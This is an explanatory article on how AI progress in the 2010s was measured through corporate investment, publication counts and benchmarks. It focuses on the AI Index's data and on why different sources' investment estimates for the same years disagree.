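# Growth of corporate AI investment, AI publications and benchmark performance in the 2010s

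## What do investment, paper counts and benchmark scores measure?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds machines for tasks such as recognising objects in photographs, translating text or playing chess. Investors put far more money into AI companies at the end of the 2010s than at the start, researchers published more papers, and AI systems scored higher on the standard tests used to compare them. These three figures became the usual evidence for how fast AI was advancing, but they measure different things, and a rise in one does not imply a rise in the others.

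The decade makes a sensible unit mainly because in 2012 a deep neural network, AlexNet, won the leading annual contest in image recognition by a wide margin. A neural network is a program that learns from examples by adjusting a large set of numbers, and a deep one passes its calculations through many successive layers. Neural networks were decades old, but the result persuaded many researchers that they would beat rival methods given enough examples and computing power. Perrault, Shoham and colleagues (2019), in *The AI Index 2019 Annual Report*, also placed a break at 2012, because the computing power behind AI results had doubled about every two years until then and every 3.4 months afterwards. The closing date is more arbitrary, since nothing in particular ended in 2019 and a series that stops there leaves out the rest of a rise.

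By the middle of the decade, people who tried to forecast AI were dissatisfied with their evidence. In *Modeling Progress in AI*, Brundage (2015) examined debates over mass unemployment and over an "intelligence explosion", a runaway process in which AI systems improve themselves. He found that participants made many claims about the pace and causes of progress, but rarely in enough detail to test or extrapolate. Forecasters of other technologies had extrapolated from numerical data with some success. Brundage wanted the same for AI, using models that relate faster hardware, better algorithms and human effort to what AI systems can do. Such models need long, consistent data series.

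### The AI Index

The best-known collection of such series is the AI Index, an annual statistical report that Stanford University first published in 2017. It grew out of the One Hundred Year Study on AI, a long-term project endowed by the computer scientist Eric Horvitz and his wife, Mary. Yoav Shoham, an emeritus professor of computer science at Stanford, conceived the index and assembled its first steering committee: Raymond Perrault of the research institute SRI International, Erik Brynjolfsson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Jack Clark of the AI company OpenAI. In Stanford News' *Stanford-led artificial intelligence index tracks emerging field*, Shoham said of discussions about AI, "In many ways, we are flying blind." The university compared the project's purpose to that of gross domestic product or a stock market index.

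The Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) now publishes the report. The ninth edition came out on 13 April 2026, according to AIhub's *2026 AI Index Report released* (2026). No edition carries the year 2020. Perrault still helps to lead it, as co-chair with Yolanda Gil of the University of Southern California.

The AI Index mostly compiles data from other organizations. For the 2019 edition, the analytics firm Quid drew the investment figures from CapIQ and Crunchbase, two commercial databases of companies, while the publisher Elsevier and Microsoft supplied counts of papers. The Index's committee can choose among suppliers and check their data, but its figures still depend on the suppliers' definitions and have the same gaps. Suppliers also change, and they revise their records, which is one reason later editions often restate the figures for earlier years.

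Some of the index's backers have a stake in AI. Google, Microsoft and the Chinese company Toutiao helped to fund the first edition, and several committee members have worked for AI firms. The project publishes the data behind its charts, so outsiders can check the calculations, but the commercial databases it draws on are harder to check.

### The three indicators

In the AI Index, corporate investment is the sum of private investment, mergers and acquisitions, public offerings of shares, and minority stakes (purchases of less than half of a company). Private investment means venture capital and similar funding of privately held AI companies above a minimum size, which was $400,000 in the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2019*. According to that report's economy chapter, private investment made up 92% of the deals in 2019 but only about half of the money.

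Quid found AI companies by searching their descriptions for the phrases "artificial intelligence", "AI", "machine learning" and "deep learning", so the investment total depends partly on how firms describe themselves. The total also leaves out what firms such as Google spend on their own AI research, staff and computers. This is a large omission, because laboratories inside big companies did much of the decade's best-known research. Acquisitions count in full, even though the money goes to the previous owners and may not fund any research.

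A paper count is the number of publications in a given year that a search or classifier labels as AI in a bibliographic database, which is a catalogue of research papers. Elsevier's Scopus holds mostly peer-reviewed work, which other specialists have vetted before publication. Perrault and colleagues noted that Microsoft Academic Graph covered more publications than Scopus but lacked some that Scopus held. Since 2025 the AI Index has used a third catalogue, OpenAlex. Two counts for the same year can therefore differ even if neither contains an error.

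A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule. ImageNet, the basis of the contest that AlexNet won, consists of labeled photographs, and a system has to name what each one contains. Its score depends on which scoring rule is chosen. "Top-1" accuracy is the share of photographs for which the system's first guess is right, and "top-5" accuracy is the share for which the right label is among its first five guesses, so the same system scores higher on top-5 for the same photographs.

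The state of the art is the best score reported on a benchmark up to a given date. To chart it for ImageNet, Perrault and colleagues searched the research literature from 2012 to November 2019 and took the top result at each point, dated to the day its paper first appeared online. Such a series can stay level or rise but never fall, and it describes the best system rather than the typical one. The three earliest entries combined the answers of several models, which usually raises accuracy, whereas the entries from 2014 onwards came from single models. This difference probably makes the gain look slightly smaller than it was.

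### Inputs and outputs

Inputs measure effort, such as money, people and computing power, while outputs measure results. Stanford HAI's *The 2017 AI Index Report* (2017) made nearly the same distinction between "how much" metrics, such as conference attendance and venture capital, and "how good" metrics, such as how well computers understand images or prove theorems. It also blurred the distinction by combining trends from academia and industry in one exploratory figure, the AI Vibrancy Index. Investment is an input. A funding total shows what investors were willing to pay, and they may have been wrong. A benchmark score is an output because it records something a system did.

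Paper counts partly measure research effort and partly research output. Writing a paper takes researchers' time, so the count rises when more people enter the field, whether or not they discover anything. But papers are also what research produces, and later researchers build on them. The AI Index has used both readings. *The AI Index 2018 Annual Report* (Shoham, Perrault and colleagues, 2018) listed papers under "volume of activity", alongside start-ups and course enrolments. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026) introduces publications as research output, then describes them as a signal of research activity and warns that their volume does not measure quality. A doubling of papers could mean twice as many discoveries, or it could equally mean that twice as many researchers made the same number of discoveries between them.

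Algorithms are also hard to classify, because a new algorithm is an output for whoever invented it and an input for whoever trains the next system. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey of AI researchers, counted algorithmic progress as an input. It asked how much less AI progress the previous decade would have brought if one of five inputs had been half as large: researcher effort, the fall in the cost of computation, work on training data, funding, or progress in algorithms. Respondents expected the greatest loss from halving the fall in computing costs and the least from halving researcher effort or algorithmic progress, though they thought all five had contributed substantially. These results are somewhat uncertain, because suspiciously many respondents answered 0% or 100% and may have misunderstood the question.

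The distinction matters because outputs can rise when researchers find better methods or when they spend more on the methods they have. Scores alone cannot separate these two explanations. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (2025) uses a production function, an economist's formula for how much output a given combination of inputs yields. Its inputs include computing power and developers' time, and its output is new models.

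### How to measure growth

The starting value S, the final value E, and the number of years n between them are enough to describe how fast a series grew.

- Growth factor: F = E ÷ S
- Compound annual rate: r = F^(1/n) − 1
- Doubling time in years: T = n × ln 2 ÷ ln F

The growth factor gives the total change. The compound annual rate is the constant yearly percentage that would carry S to E in n years, with each year's growth building on the last. The doubling time expresses the same pace as the number of years in which the series would double. (The symbol ln stands for the natural logarithm, and ln 2 is about 0.693.)

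Perrault and colleagues reported that AI start-ups raised $1.3 billion in 2010 and $40.4 billion in 2018. That is about a 31-fold increase in eight years, or about 54% a year compounded. At that rate, funding doubled about every 1.6 years.

The same page of the report, however, gives an average annual growth rate of "over 48%". The difference is not trivial. Growth of 48% a year for eight years multiplies the starting sum by 23 rather than 31, and would have brought funding in 2018 to about $30 billion, some $10 billion short of the reported figure. "Average growth rate" has several meanings, and the same two end values give very different answers:

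| Method | Calculation | Result per year |
|---|---|---|
| Compound annual rate | 31.1^(1/8) − 1 | 54% |
| Compound rate, counting nine calendar years instead of eight intervals | 31.1^(1/9) − 1 | 46% |
| Logarithmic difference | ln 31.1 ÷ 8 | 43% |
| Total percentage rise divided by the number of years | 3,008% ÷ 8 | 376% |

None of these comes to 48%. A simple average of the eight yearly percentages couldn't give 48% either, because it is never lower than the compound rate. (A series that goes from 100 to 200 and back to 100 grows by 100% and then shrinks by 50%, so the simple average is a gain of 25% a year, although the compound rate is zero.) A trend line through all nine yearly values might give 48%, since it also uses the years in the middle. The logarithmic method is respectable, and the 2019 edition used it for a map of AI job advertisements in the American states. But a reader who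 takes the 43% for a compound rate will underestimate the growth considerably.

A 300% increase is also easy to mistake for a threefold rise, but it is a fourfold one. Perrault and colleagues reported that the number of peer-reviewed AI papers grew by more than 300% between 1998 and 2018. A fourfold rise over twenty years is only about 7% a year, which doubles the number every ten years.

Growth can also look dramatic because it starts from a tiny base. An extra $1.3 billion would have doubled start-up funding in 2010 but added only 3% in 2018. The AI Index found that, among American states, AI job postings grew fastest in Wyoming between 2010 and 2019, at over 70% a year, and attributed this to a very small starting number. California had by far the most AI postings, with more than 93,000 since 2018.

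A small base also magnifies the effect of errors. If the databases had missed half of the funding in 2010, the true figure would be $2.6 billion, and the growth factor would fall from 31 to about 16 and the compound rate from 54% to 41%. The same $1.3 billion error in the 2018 figure would hardly change either. This is a concern for AI because records are often thinnest for the earliest years of a series.

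Finally, a growth rate is hard to interpret without its first and last years. Shoham and colleagues found that the number of papers on neural networks in Scopus grew by 3% a year from 2010 to 2014 and by 37% a year from 2014 to 2017. The number would take more than 23 years to double at the first rate and just over two at the second. The average for the whole period, about 16% a year, is far from both. An incomplete year can also look like a decline. The 2019 edition put start-up funding for 2019 at $37.4 billion, less than in 2018, but it counted funding only up to 4 November.

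These formulas work well for money and papers, which have no upper limit, but poorly for benchmark scores, most of which stop at 100%. A system that already scores 90% can never double its score. A system that improves from 60% to 90% accuracy raises its score by a factor of only 1.5, but it cuts its errors by a factor of four, from 40 in every hundred to 10.

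## How much money went into AI companies during the 2010s?

Worldwide corporate investment in AI rose about sevenfold, from $14.6 billion in 2013 to $103.3 billion in 2019, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Quid supplied the data, which start in 2013. Different editions of the report give different figures for the same year, so it is safest to calculate growth within a single edition.

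| Year | Corporate investment ($ billion) | Change on the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 14.6 | |
| 2014 | 19.0 | +31% |
| 2015 | 25.4 | +34% |
| 2016 | 33.8 | +33% |
| 2017 | 53.7 | +59% |
| 2018 | 79.6 | +48% |
| 2019 | 103.3 | +30% |
| 2020 | 221.9 | +115% |

Annual investment in AI companies grew by a factor of 7.1 from 2013 to 2019, or about 39% a year, which means it doubled every 2.1 years. Growth rose from about 32% a year between 2013 and 2016 to about 45% a year between 2016 and 2019. More than half of the $329 billion invested over the seven years came in 2018 and 2019.

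Extending the series to 2020 raises the growth factor from 7.1 to 15 and the annual growth rate from 39% to 48%. However, most of the jump in 2020 came from kinds of deal that had been fairly small until then.

Adjusting for inflation reduces the growth factor only slightly, from 7.1 to roughly 6.5, because US consumer prices rose by about 10% between 2013 and 2019. Our World in Data's *Global external corporate deals involving AI companies, by type* (2026) makes this adjustment with the US consumer price index, since no price index exists for what AI companies buy. The adjusted figures therefore reflect the money's general purchasing power, not how much computing or research it paid for. That amount may have grown faster than the dollars did, because some important AI technology became much cheaper.

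### Types of deal

Private investment was the largest part of the total in 2019, at $58.2 billion, or 56%. Mergers and acquisitions came to $36.4 billion, and public offerings and minority stakes made up the remaining $8.7 billion.

Private investment made up a much larger share of deals than of dollars. In the 2019 edition of the AI Index, it accounted for 92% of deals, acquisitions for just over 4%, and minority stakes and public offerings together for 3%. If these shares also hold for the deals behind the 2026 edition's dollar figures, the average acquisition was about 14 times as large as the average private investment. A few acquisitions can therefore shift the yearly total, while private investment is spread over thousands of funding rounds and changes more smoothly.

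| $ billion | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private investment | 25.7 | 43.1 | 58.2 | 73.8 |
| Mergers and acquisitions | 24.7 | 21.9 | 36.4 | 39.8 |
| Minority stakes and public offerings | 3.3 | 14.6 | 8.7 | 108.3 |
| Total | 53.7 | 79.6 | 103.3 | 221.9 |

Acquisitions fell in 2018 and then rose by two thirds in 2019, while private investment rose every year. According to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023*, private investment in 2022 was $91.9 billion, 18 times the 2013 figure, which implies about $5 billion in 2013. On that basis, private investment grew about elevenfold from 2013 to 2019, or roughly 50% a year, and its share of total corporate investment rose from about a third to more than half.

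Private investment rose by 27% in 2020 and acquisitions by 9%, too little to explain why the total more than doubled. The chart in Stanford HAI's *2025 AI Index report* (2025) puts minority stakes at $88.2 billion that year and public offerings at $20.1 billion. Together these account for about 84% of the increase over 2019. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) instead attributed most of the 2020 money to acquisitions, such as the chipmaker Nvidia's purchase of Mellanox Technologies, and suggested that the pandemic had pushed struggling small businesses into mergers. Quid's later records do not support this account, because acquisitions make up only 18% of the revised total. 2019 is probably a better end point than 2020 for measuring the growth of AI companies during the decade.

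### How one deal can bend the curve

The clearest example of a single deal distorting the series is the 2014 public offering of Alibaba, a Chinese online retailer, which raised about $25 billion. The 2019 AI Index attributed the 2014 jump in public offerings to it. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2022* still put corporate investment at $29.2 billion in 2014 and $15.0 billion in 2015, a drop that could be mistaken for a sudden loss of investor interest in AI.

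A spike like this distorts growth rates particularly badly at the start of a series. In the 2022 edition's figures, investment grew by 18% a year from 2014 to 2019, but by 45% a year from 2015 to 2019. The 2026 series puts the 2014 total at $19.0 billion, less than the Alibaba offering alone raised, so Quid seems to have removed or reclassified the deal. Annual growth to 2019 is now 40% from 2014 and 42% from 2015.

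Such a deal may also have little to do with AI. Once Quid classes a firm as an AI company, the total includes the full value of the deal, whatever else the firm does. Alibaba used AI, but people who bought its shares in 2014 were mainly buying part of an online marketplace.

### Sectors

Self-driving vehicles attracted more private investment than any other use of AI. They received $7.7 billion, or 9.9% of the total, according to Quid's figures in the 2019 AI Index. Drug discovery and cancer therapy followed with $4.7 billion, facial recognition with about the same, video content with $3.6 billion, and fraud detection and finance with $3.1 billion.

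The text of that edition gives these as sums for "the last year", but a note to the chart gives the period as January 2018 to October 2019. The note must be right, because the $7.7 billion for vehicle companies is 9.9% of about $78 billion. That total matches the $40.4 billion that start-ups raised in 2018 plus the $37.4 billion they had raised in 2019 by early November. Vehicle companies therefore received closer to $4 billion a year.

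Quid sorted the companies into 36 sectors, and the top five received only about 30% of the funding. Between July 2018 and July 2019, the most common funded start-ups were in data tools (5.5% of companies), fashion and retail technology (4.7%) and industrial automation (4.3%). Vehicles led in dollars but were not among the top five sectors by number of companies, so their funding went to relatively few companies that each raised a lot.

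Vehicles have an even larger lead in data from the market-analysis firm Preqin, used by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries. The OECD's *A sharp increase in AI-related venture capitalist investments could transform global economies* reports that vehicles received 30% of the venture capital that went to American AI firms between 2012 and 2020, and 41% of what went to Chinese ones. The OECD's category also includes "related mobility technologies", which probably explains much of the difference from Quid's 9.9%. Vehicles appear to have ranked first in the 2010s, but their share depends on how broadly the category is defined.

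Vehicles kept their lead in 2020 in the OECD data but not in Quid's. According to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report*, which used Quid's data, private investment in AI for drug discovery reached $13.8 billion that year, about 4.5 times the 2019 figure, while vehicles received $4.5 billion. In the OECD data, vehicles received $19 billion, compared with $12 billion for healthcare, drugs and biotechnology.

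In a talk summarised in *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020), Daria Mehra of Quid said that start-ups in the United States and Europe shared an interest in medical technology, text analysis and retail, while Chinese start-ups concentrated on industrial automation, facial recognition and education.

### The United States and China

American companies raised more money than those of any other country, but Chinese companies came close in 2018. Quid's figures for the twelve months to July 2019, published in the 2019 AI Index, show that the two markets were quite different.

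| July 2018 to July 2019 | Funded companies | Private investment | Average per company |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,749 | $19.8 billion | $11.3 million |
| China | 486 | $16.6 billion | $34.1 million |
| Europe | 993 | $4.6 billion | $4.7 million |
| India | 139 | $0.4 billion | $2.6 million |
| World | 4,403 | $55.7 billion | $12.6 million |

China had 11% of the AI companies and 30% of the investment. The average Chinese start-up received three times as much as the average American one. The 2019 edition attributed China's near-parity in 2018 to exceptionally large investments in a few firms, so the national total could fall as quickly as it rose.

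Investment in AI companies fell late in the decade, although sources date the peak differently. Zachary Arnold of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, in Brookings' *What investment trends reveal about the global AI landscape*, found a boom from 2015 to 2017 and a sharp decline over the next two years. The OECD data show a spike in both 2017 and 2018 and a slump in 2019, while the AI Index identifies 2018 as the exceptional year. A few very large deals could explain the disagreement, since a database that omits one or dates it differently may shift the peak by a year.

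According to Arnold, Chinese AI companies attracted $5.4 billion in disclosed investment in 2019, compared with $25.2 billion for American companies. Chinese investment was 71% higher than in 2015, while American investment had almost tripled. The number of Chinese deals more than quadrupled over the same period, from about 70 to 297. Disclosed investment per Chinese deal therefore fell from about $45 million to $18 million, which was roughly the American average in 2019. These averages are rough because the parties to many deals do not disclose the amount. Although total Chinese investment had fallen from its peak by 2019, more Chinese companies were finding investors than in 2015. Arnold also noted that the boom and decline matched broader trends in China's technology sector, which suggests that investors had not turned against AI in particular.

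Investment grew even faster in some smaller markets. Disclosed investment in Israeli AI companies rose about twelvefold between 2015 and 2019, to $3.1 billion, according to the Brookings article. Israel also ranked first in the 2019 AI Index for investment relative to population, ahead of Singapore and Iceland.

All of these comparisons probably understate AI investment in China, because they leave out most government money. Stanford HAI's 2026 edition cites an estimate that Chinese "guidance funds", which the state sets up to pursue both profit and government priorities, put $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023. It also counts $131.8 billion of private investment in Chinese AI companies from 2013 to 2025. The periods differ, but state funds may well have supplied more money than private investors.

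### Deal sizes and newly funded companies

Most private investments in AI companies were small, and a few large deals accounted for a large share of the money. Quid counted 15,798 private investments of more than $400,000 between 2014 and early November 2019, with an average size of about $8.6 million, according to the 2019 AI Index. In 2020, the earliest year for which Stanford HAI's 2022 edition of the index breaks down deals by size, 92% of the private investments with a known value were below $50 million, and only 97 were of $100 million or more. Even if each of those 97 deals was at the bottom of its size band, together they brought in at least $12.8 billion, more than a quarter of the year's private investment as counted in the 2022 edition.

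Deals also became larger. The OECD found that between 2012 and 2020 the median venture-capital investment in AI grew, very large investments became more common, and early-stage deals made up a shrinking share. A few giant deals can raise an average but hardly affect the median, so ordinary deals must have grown too.

The number of companies that received money is harder to establish. According to the 2019 AI Index, more than 3,000 AI companies obtained funding in 2018, but this includes firms that had raised money before. The AI Index also counts newly funded companies separately. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* described a sharp decline in this count from a peak in 2017 and concluded that more money was going to fewer start-ups. Stanford HAI's *2022 AI Index Report* gave 1,051 newly funded companies for 2019, 762 for 2020 and 746 for 2021.

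Much of this decline may not have been real. Stanford HAI's 2023 edition counted 1,669 newly funded companies for 2021, more than twice the 746 in the 2022 edition, although both used the same $1.5 million threshold. Quid had widened its coverage between the two editions. Small deals also often take a long time to reach the databases, so the most recent years of a series always look too low, especially for young companies that have raised little money. The figures on deal size show that investment was concentrated, but there is only weak evidence that fewer new companies were finding investors at the end of the decade.

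### Was it an AI boom or a venture-capital boom?

Investors put more money into young companies of all kinds during the 2010s, so AI companies would have received more even without any special interest in AI. But AI's share of all venture capital also rose, from about 3% in 2012 to 15% in 2016 and over 21% in 2020, according to OECD data summarised by the think tank ITIF (the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation). In 2020 AI start-ups received $75 billion of the $340 billion total, 28 times what they had received in 2012.

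AI's share of venture capital rose about 7.4-fold between 2012 and 2020, from 3% to 22%. The rest of the growth in AI funding came from total venture capital, which grew about 3.8-fold. Had AI kept its 2012 share, it would have received about $10 billion in 2020 instead of $75 billion. On these figures, the shift towards AI contributed more than the general boom in venture capital. Most of that shift had happened by 2016, before the years in which corporate investment in AI grew fastest.

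AI's share of venture capital in 2012 is the weakest number in this calculation. The OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025* puts AI investment that year at $8.3 billion, whereas the earlier study put it below $3 billion. If the estimate for all venture capital stayed about the same, AI's share in 2012 was nearer 9% than 3%. The share would then have risen only about 2.4-fold by 2020, less than venture capital as a whole, and the general boom in venture capital would account for more of the growth in AI investment than the rise in AI's share. The OECD has probably revised the 2020 figure upwards too, which would make the rise in AI's share somewhat larger.

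The summary of Mehra's talk in *Measurement in AI Policy* distinguishes companies that produce new AI from those that apply it, and adds that some are "just posers" that write AI into their descriptions. As AI became fashionable, more companies had a reason to do this, and each one that did shifted its funding from the rest of venture capital to the AI total. Part of the rise in AI's share of venture capital may therefore reflect new descriptions of much the same businesses.

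The end of the general boom suggests that AI companies had benefited both from plentiful venture capital and from investors' interest in AI itself. Venture capital of all kinds peaked at over $800 billion in 2021, and AI investment fell by about half over the next two years, according to the OECD, so AI companies did depend on general market conditions. But AI's share of venture capital kept rising, from 30% in 2022 to 61% in 2025, which would be hard to explain if the general boom had been the only cause.

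Corporate AI investment reached $581.7 billion in 2025, according to Stanford HAI, more than from 2013 to 2020 combined.

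## Why do estimates of AI investment disagree?

Published estimates of worldwide investment in AI companies in 2019 range from $26.6 billion to $103.3 billion. The lowest comes from the research firm CB Insights, whose figures VentureBeat (2020) reported, and the highest from the 2026 edition of Stanford HAI's AI Index. Perrault and colleagues gave "over $70B" in the 2019 edition, while the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2021* put the total at $48.9 billion. Research by Zachary Arnold at Georgetown University's CSET found nearly $40 billion.

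| Estimate for 2019 | $ billion | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| CB Insights, in VentureBeat | 26.6 | Funding of AI start-ups |
| CSET | nearly 40 | Venture capital, private equity and acquisitions with disclosed values, in privately held companies |
| AI Index, 2021 edition | 48.9 | Private investment, acquisitions, public offerings and minority stakes |
| Perrault and colleagues, 2019 edition | over 70 | The same four types of deal, for about ten months |
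| Stanford HAI, 2026 edition | 103.3 | The same four types of deal |

The estimates disagree partly because the sources count different things. But the highest of the three AI Index figures is more than twice the lowest, even though all three cover the same types of deal and come from the same supplier, Quid.

### Three editions, three totals

Splitting each AI Index total by type of deal shows where the editions part ways.

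| 2019, $ billion | 2019 edition | 2021 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private investment | 37.4 | 38.7 | 58.2 |
| Mergers and acquisitions | 34 | 8.5 | 36.4 |
| Public offerings and minority stakes | 7 | 1.7 | 8.7 |
| Total | about 78 | 48.9 | 103.3 |

The 2021 amounts come from the labels on that edition's chart. They agree with the growth rates in its text, which are 5.7% in 2019 and 9.3% in 2020 for private investment, and 121.7% in 2020 for acquisitions. But they contradict the text's statement that acquisitions made up the majority of investment in 2020, since acquisitions were $18.9 billion of the $67.9 billion total, or 28%.

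The components in the 2019 edition add up to about $78 billion, which its highlights rounded down to "over $70B". The highlights also labeled the whole sum "private AI investment", although nearly half of it was acquisitions and public offerings. Tech Brew (2019) and VentureBeat repeated the label. The $70 billion figure is more than 2.6 times CB Insights' $26.6 billion, but the 2019 edition's actual figure for private investment was $37.4 billion, only 1.4 times CB Insights' figure.

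The 2021 edition's total for 2019 is about $29 billion lower than the 2019 edition's, and acquisitions account for nearly 90% of the difference. The figure for private investment hardly changed, even though the 2019 edition's data ended on 4 November.

The technical appendices rule out some explanations. Quid used the same four search phrases for both editions, but its database grew from 1.8 million company profiles to 3.6 million. Perrault and colleagues limited their chart of corporate investment to companies that had raised more than $400,000. In 2021, the AI Index kept this limit only for its charts of private investment. Both changes should have raised the total.

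One possible explanation is the dating of large acquisitions. The 2021 edition lists Nvidia's purchase of Mellanox and the consulting firm Capgemini's purchase of Altran Technologies as examples for 2020. The buyers announced both deals in 2019 and completed them in 2020. Together the deals were worth more than $10 billion, so switching from announcement dates to completion dates would move that amount from 2019 to 2020. Neither appendix gives Quid's rule on dates, and even then these two deals would explain less than half of the fall. Quid may also have decided that some large targets were not AI companies, as it seems to have done with Alibaba.

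The total for 2019 then rose by $54 billion between the 2021 and 2026 editions. Acquisitions contributed $28 billion of the increase, private investment $20 billion, and public offerings and minority stakes $7 billion. The figure for acquisitions returned to roughly its level in the 2019 edition. The figure for private investment was similar in the 2019 and 2021 editions but higher in the 2026 edition.

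The estimate of private investment most likely rose because of wider coverage. Quid expanded its database during these years, and the AI Index's count of newly funded companies for 2021 more than doubled from one edition to the next. Wider coverage is a less convincing explanation for the change in acquisitions, because most databases would already have recorded a takeover worth billions. A few decisions about how to treat large deals could easily account for that change. Stanford HAI does not explain the revision in its investment section.

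### What makes a company an AI company?

Quid's keyword search depends on how companies describe themselves, and its software can analyse at most 7,000 companies at once. For the charts of private investment, an algorithm therefore chose the 7,000 most relevant of about 7,500 companies. The 2021 appendix repeats both numbers from 2019, even though the underlying database had doubled in the meantime. Either the number of matching companies stayed the same or nobody updated the text.

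The OECD identifies AI companies using Preqin's data, which sorts companies by industry and technology, and its own automated analysis of the words in company descriptions. In its 2026 update, the OECD advises caution in comparing different versions of the data, because the AI-related concepts that its algorithm identifies may change over time, so a company can be reclassified as an AI company without changing its business.

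CSET used a narrower definition, counting only privately held, for-profit companies that focus on AI. It called the definition of an AI company inherently subjective and said "AI hype" makes the estimates more uncertain. But it thought its main findings, especially those in which it had high confidence, were unlikely to change under other reasonable definitions. These findings are mostly comparisons, such as the American lead over China, and comparisons are usually more robust than totals.

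Nvidia's purchase of Mellanox shows how much an estimate can depend on one classification. Mellanox made equipment that connects computers in data centers. AI developers need such equipment to train large models, but banks, weather forecasters and websites also use it. Nvidia paid about $7 billion, more than a third of the total value of acquisitions that the 2021 edition counted for 2020. CSET's definition would exclude the purchase because Mellanox was a listed company. A third approach would be to count only the part of the price that reflected Mellanox's AI business, but nobody outside the two companies could say how much that was.

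Even descriptions of the same data differ on whether it includes public companies. Quid's appendices from 2019 and 2021 describe the data as covering both private and public companies, while Our World in Data's *Global corporate investment in AI* (2026), which republishes the 2026 series, describes it as covering only private ones. If that is strictly true, the purchase of Mellanox should no longer be in the total. But the description may equally be a simplification, since most of the companies in the series are private.

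The 2019 edition of the AI Index acknowledged that there was no agreed way to label AI investment. It suggested a standard system for distinguishing between companies that produce AI technology, companies that use it, and companies not really involved in AI. None of the series discussed here reports the three groups separately, although doing so would resolve much of the disagreement.

### Which deals count?

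The sources count different kinds of investment. The OECD counts only venture capital. CSET adds private equity and acquisitions, and the AI Index also includes public offerings and minority stakes.

These choices can make estimates agree by accident. CSET's total for 2019 was nearly $40 billion, and the AI Index's 2021 edition gave $38.7 billion for private investment. The two figures don't confirm each other, because CSET's includes acquisitions and the AI Index's does not. Without acquisitions, CSET's total would be lower than the AI Index's by nearly the value of the acquisitions.

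The types of deal counted also affect comparisons between countries. CSET found that China's share of the market shrinks considerably when acquisitions are included, possibly because Chinese restrictions on foreign investment discourage takeovers. American companies received 64% of disclosed investment in CSET's data for 2019, but 36% in the AI Index's figures for the twelve months to July 2019, which include only private investment. The types of deal counted explain only some of this difference, because the AI Index's period also includes part of 2018, an exceptional year for China.

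Public offerings and minority stakes had little effect on the total for 2019 but a large effect on the total for 2020. The 2021 edition attributed about $7 billion to them in 2020, compared with $108 billion in the 2026 edition. The later edition's estimate of corporate investment in 2020 is therefore 3.3 times as high, and most of the difference comes from deals that venture-capital databases leave out.

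### Missing and late deals

Buyers and investors often keep prices secret. Quid leaves such deals out of its totals, which are therefore too low. CSET first added up the disclosed values of more than 3,100 deals, then estimated the undisclosed ones. It concluded that the worldwide market could be twice as large as the public data indicate, or nearly $80 billion in 2019. The estimates made a particularly large difference for acquisitions, whose total value outside China between 2015 and 2019 may have exceeded that of venture capital once undisclosed deals were included.

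For some of its published data, the OECD fills in missing deal values with a median, the middle value when deals are ordered by size. This is much more cautious than using the mean, which a few huge deals pull upwards. In 2025 the median AI deal in the OECD's data was worth $5 million and the mean was $35.8 million. If a thousand deals had no published price, using the median would add $5 billion to the total, while using the mean would add $35.8 billion. The mean is probably too high, since companies like to publicise large funding rounds, but the median could miss a few very large secret deals.

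Databases also record many deals late. According to the OECD, Preqin often adds deals retroactively, particularly small ones. The OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence* (2021) examined 8,300 companies and 20,549 deals between 2012 and 2020 and extrapolated to account for some missing deals. The 2026 update covers more than 33,000 companies and nearly 85,000 deals through the end of 2025.

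Five more years of investment cannot easily account for all of the extra deals, because investors would have had to make nearly 13,000 a year from 2021 to 2025. The OECD's total and mean deal size imply only about 7,200 deals with a known value in 2025, a record year for AI venture capital. Deals without a known value would raise that number, but many of the extra deals probably date from the 2010s. Some would be deals that were reported late, and others would be deals by companies that the OECD had not previously classed as AI.

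The revision matters most at the start of the series, where it raised the 2012 figure from under $3 billion to $8.3 billion. In the first study, AI venture capital grew by 52% a year between 2012 and 2020. If the 2020 figure had stayed at about $75 billion, the revised rate would be 32%. The revision probably raised the 2020 figure too, so the revised rate should lie between 32% and 52%.

The minimum size for including a company has little effect on investment totals. The AI Index raised its minimum for private investment from $400,000 to $1.5 million between its 2021 and 2026 editions, which should have lowered its figures, but its estimate of private investment in 2019 rose by half. The minimum applies to the total a company has raised, so each company between the two limits has received less than $1.5 million. Removing a thousand of them would lower the totals by less than $1.5 billion,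 spread over several years. The minimum has a much greater effect on counts of companies, because there are many small start-ups.

A minimum of this kind also causes old figures to rise slightly in later editions. For example, a start-up might raise $1 million in 2019 and another $5 million in 2021. An edition published in 2020 would leave out the first million because the start-up was still below the $1.5 million minimum. An edition published after the second round would add that million to the total for 2019.

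### Inflation and dollar years

Two estimates of the same deals can differ because only one is adjusted for inflation. The AI Index and the OECD publish amounts in the dollars of each year. Our World in Data converts the AI Index series into constant 2021 dollars, which reflect what a dollar could buy in 2021. US consumer prices rose by about 6% between 2019 and 2021, so the $103.3 billion for 2019 becomes roughly $109 billion.

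The adjustment makes little difference to a comparison of 2015 with 2019, but it matters more over longer periods. It also often causes small discrepancies between websites that use the same data.

### Do the sources agree on growth?

Sources that disagree about the level of investment can still agree about its growth. A series that always captures half of the true amount shows the correct growth rate, because the missing half cancels out:

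Measured growth factor = true growth factor × (share captured in the last year ÷ share captured in the first year)

Errors in an estimate distort measured growth only if the share of investment it captures changes over time. Comparing the 2021 and 2026 editions of the AI Index is a good test of this, because their data overlap for six years.

| Year | 2021 edition, $ billion | 2026 edition, $ billion | Later figure ÷ earlier figure |
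|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 12.8 | 25.4 | 2.0 |
| 2016 | 17.7 | 33.8 | 1.9 |
| 2017 | about 44 | 53.7 | 1.2 |
| 2018 | about 44 | 79.6 | 1.8 |
| 2019 | 48.9 | 103.3 | 2.1 |
| 2020 | 67.9 | 221.9 | 3.3 |

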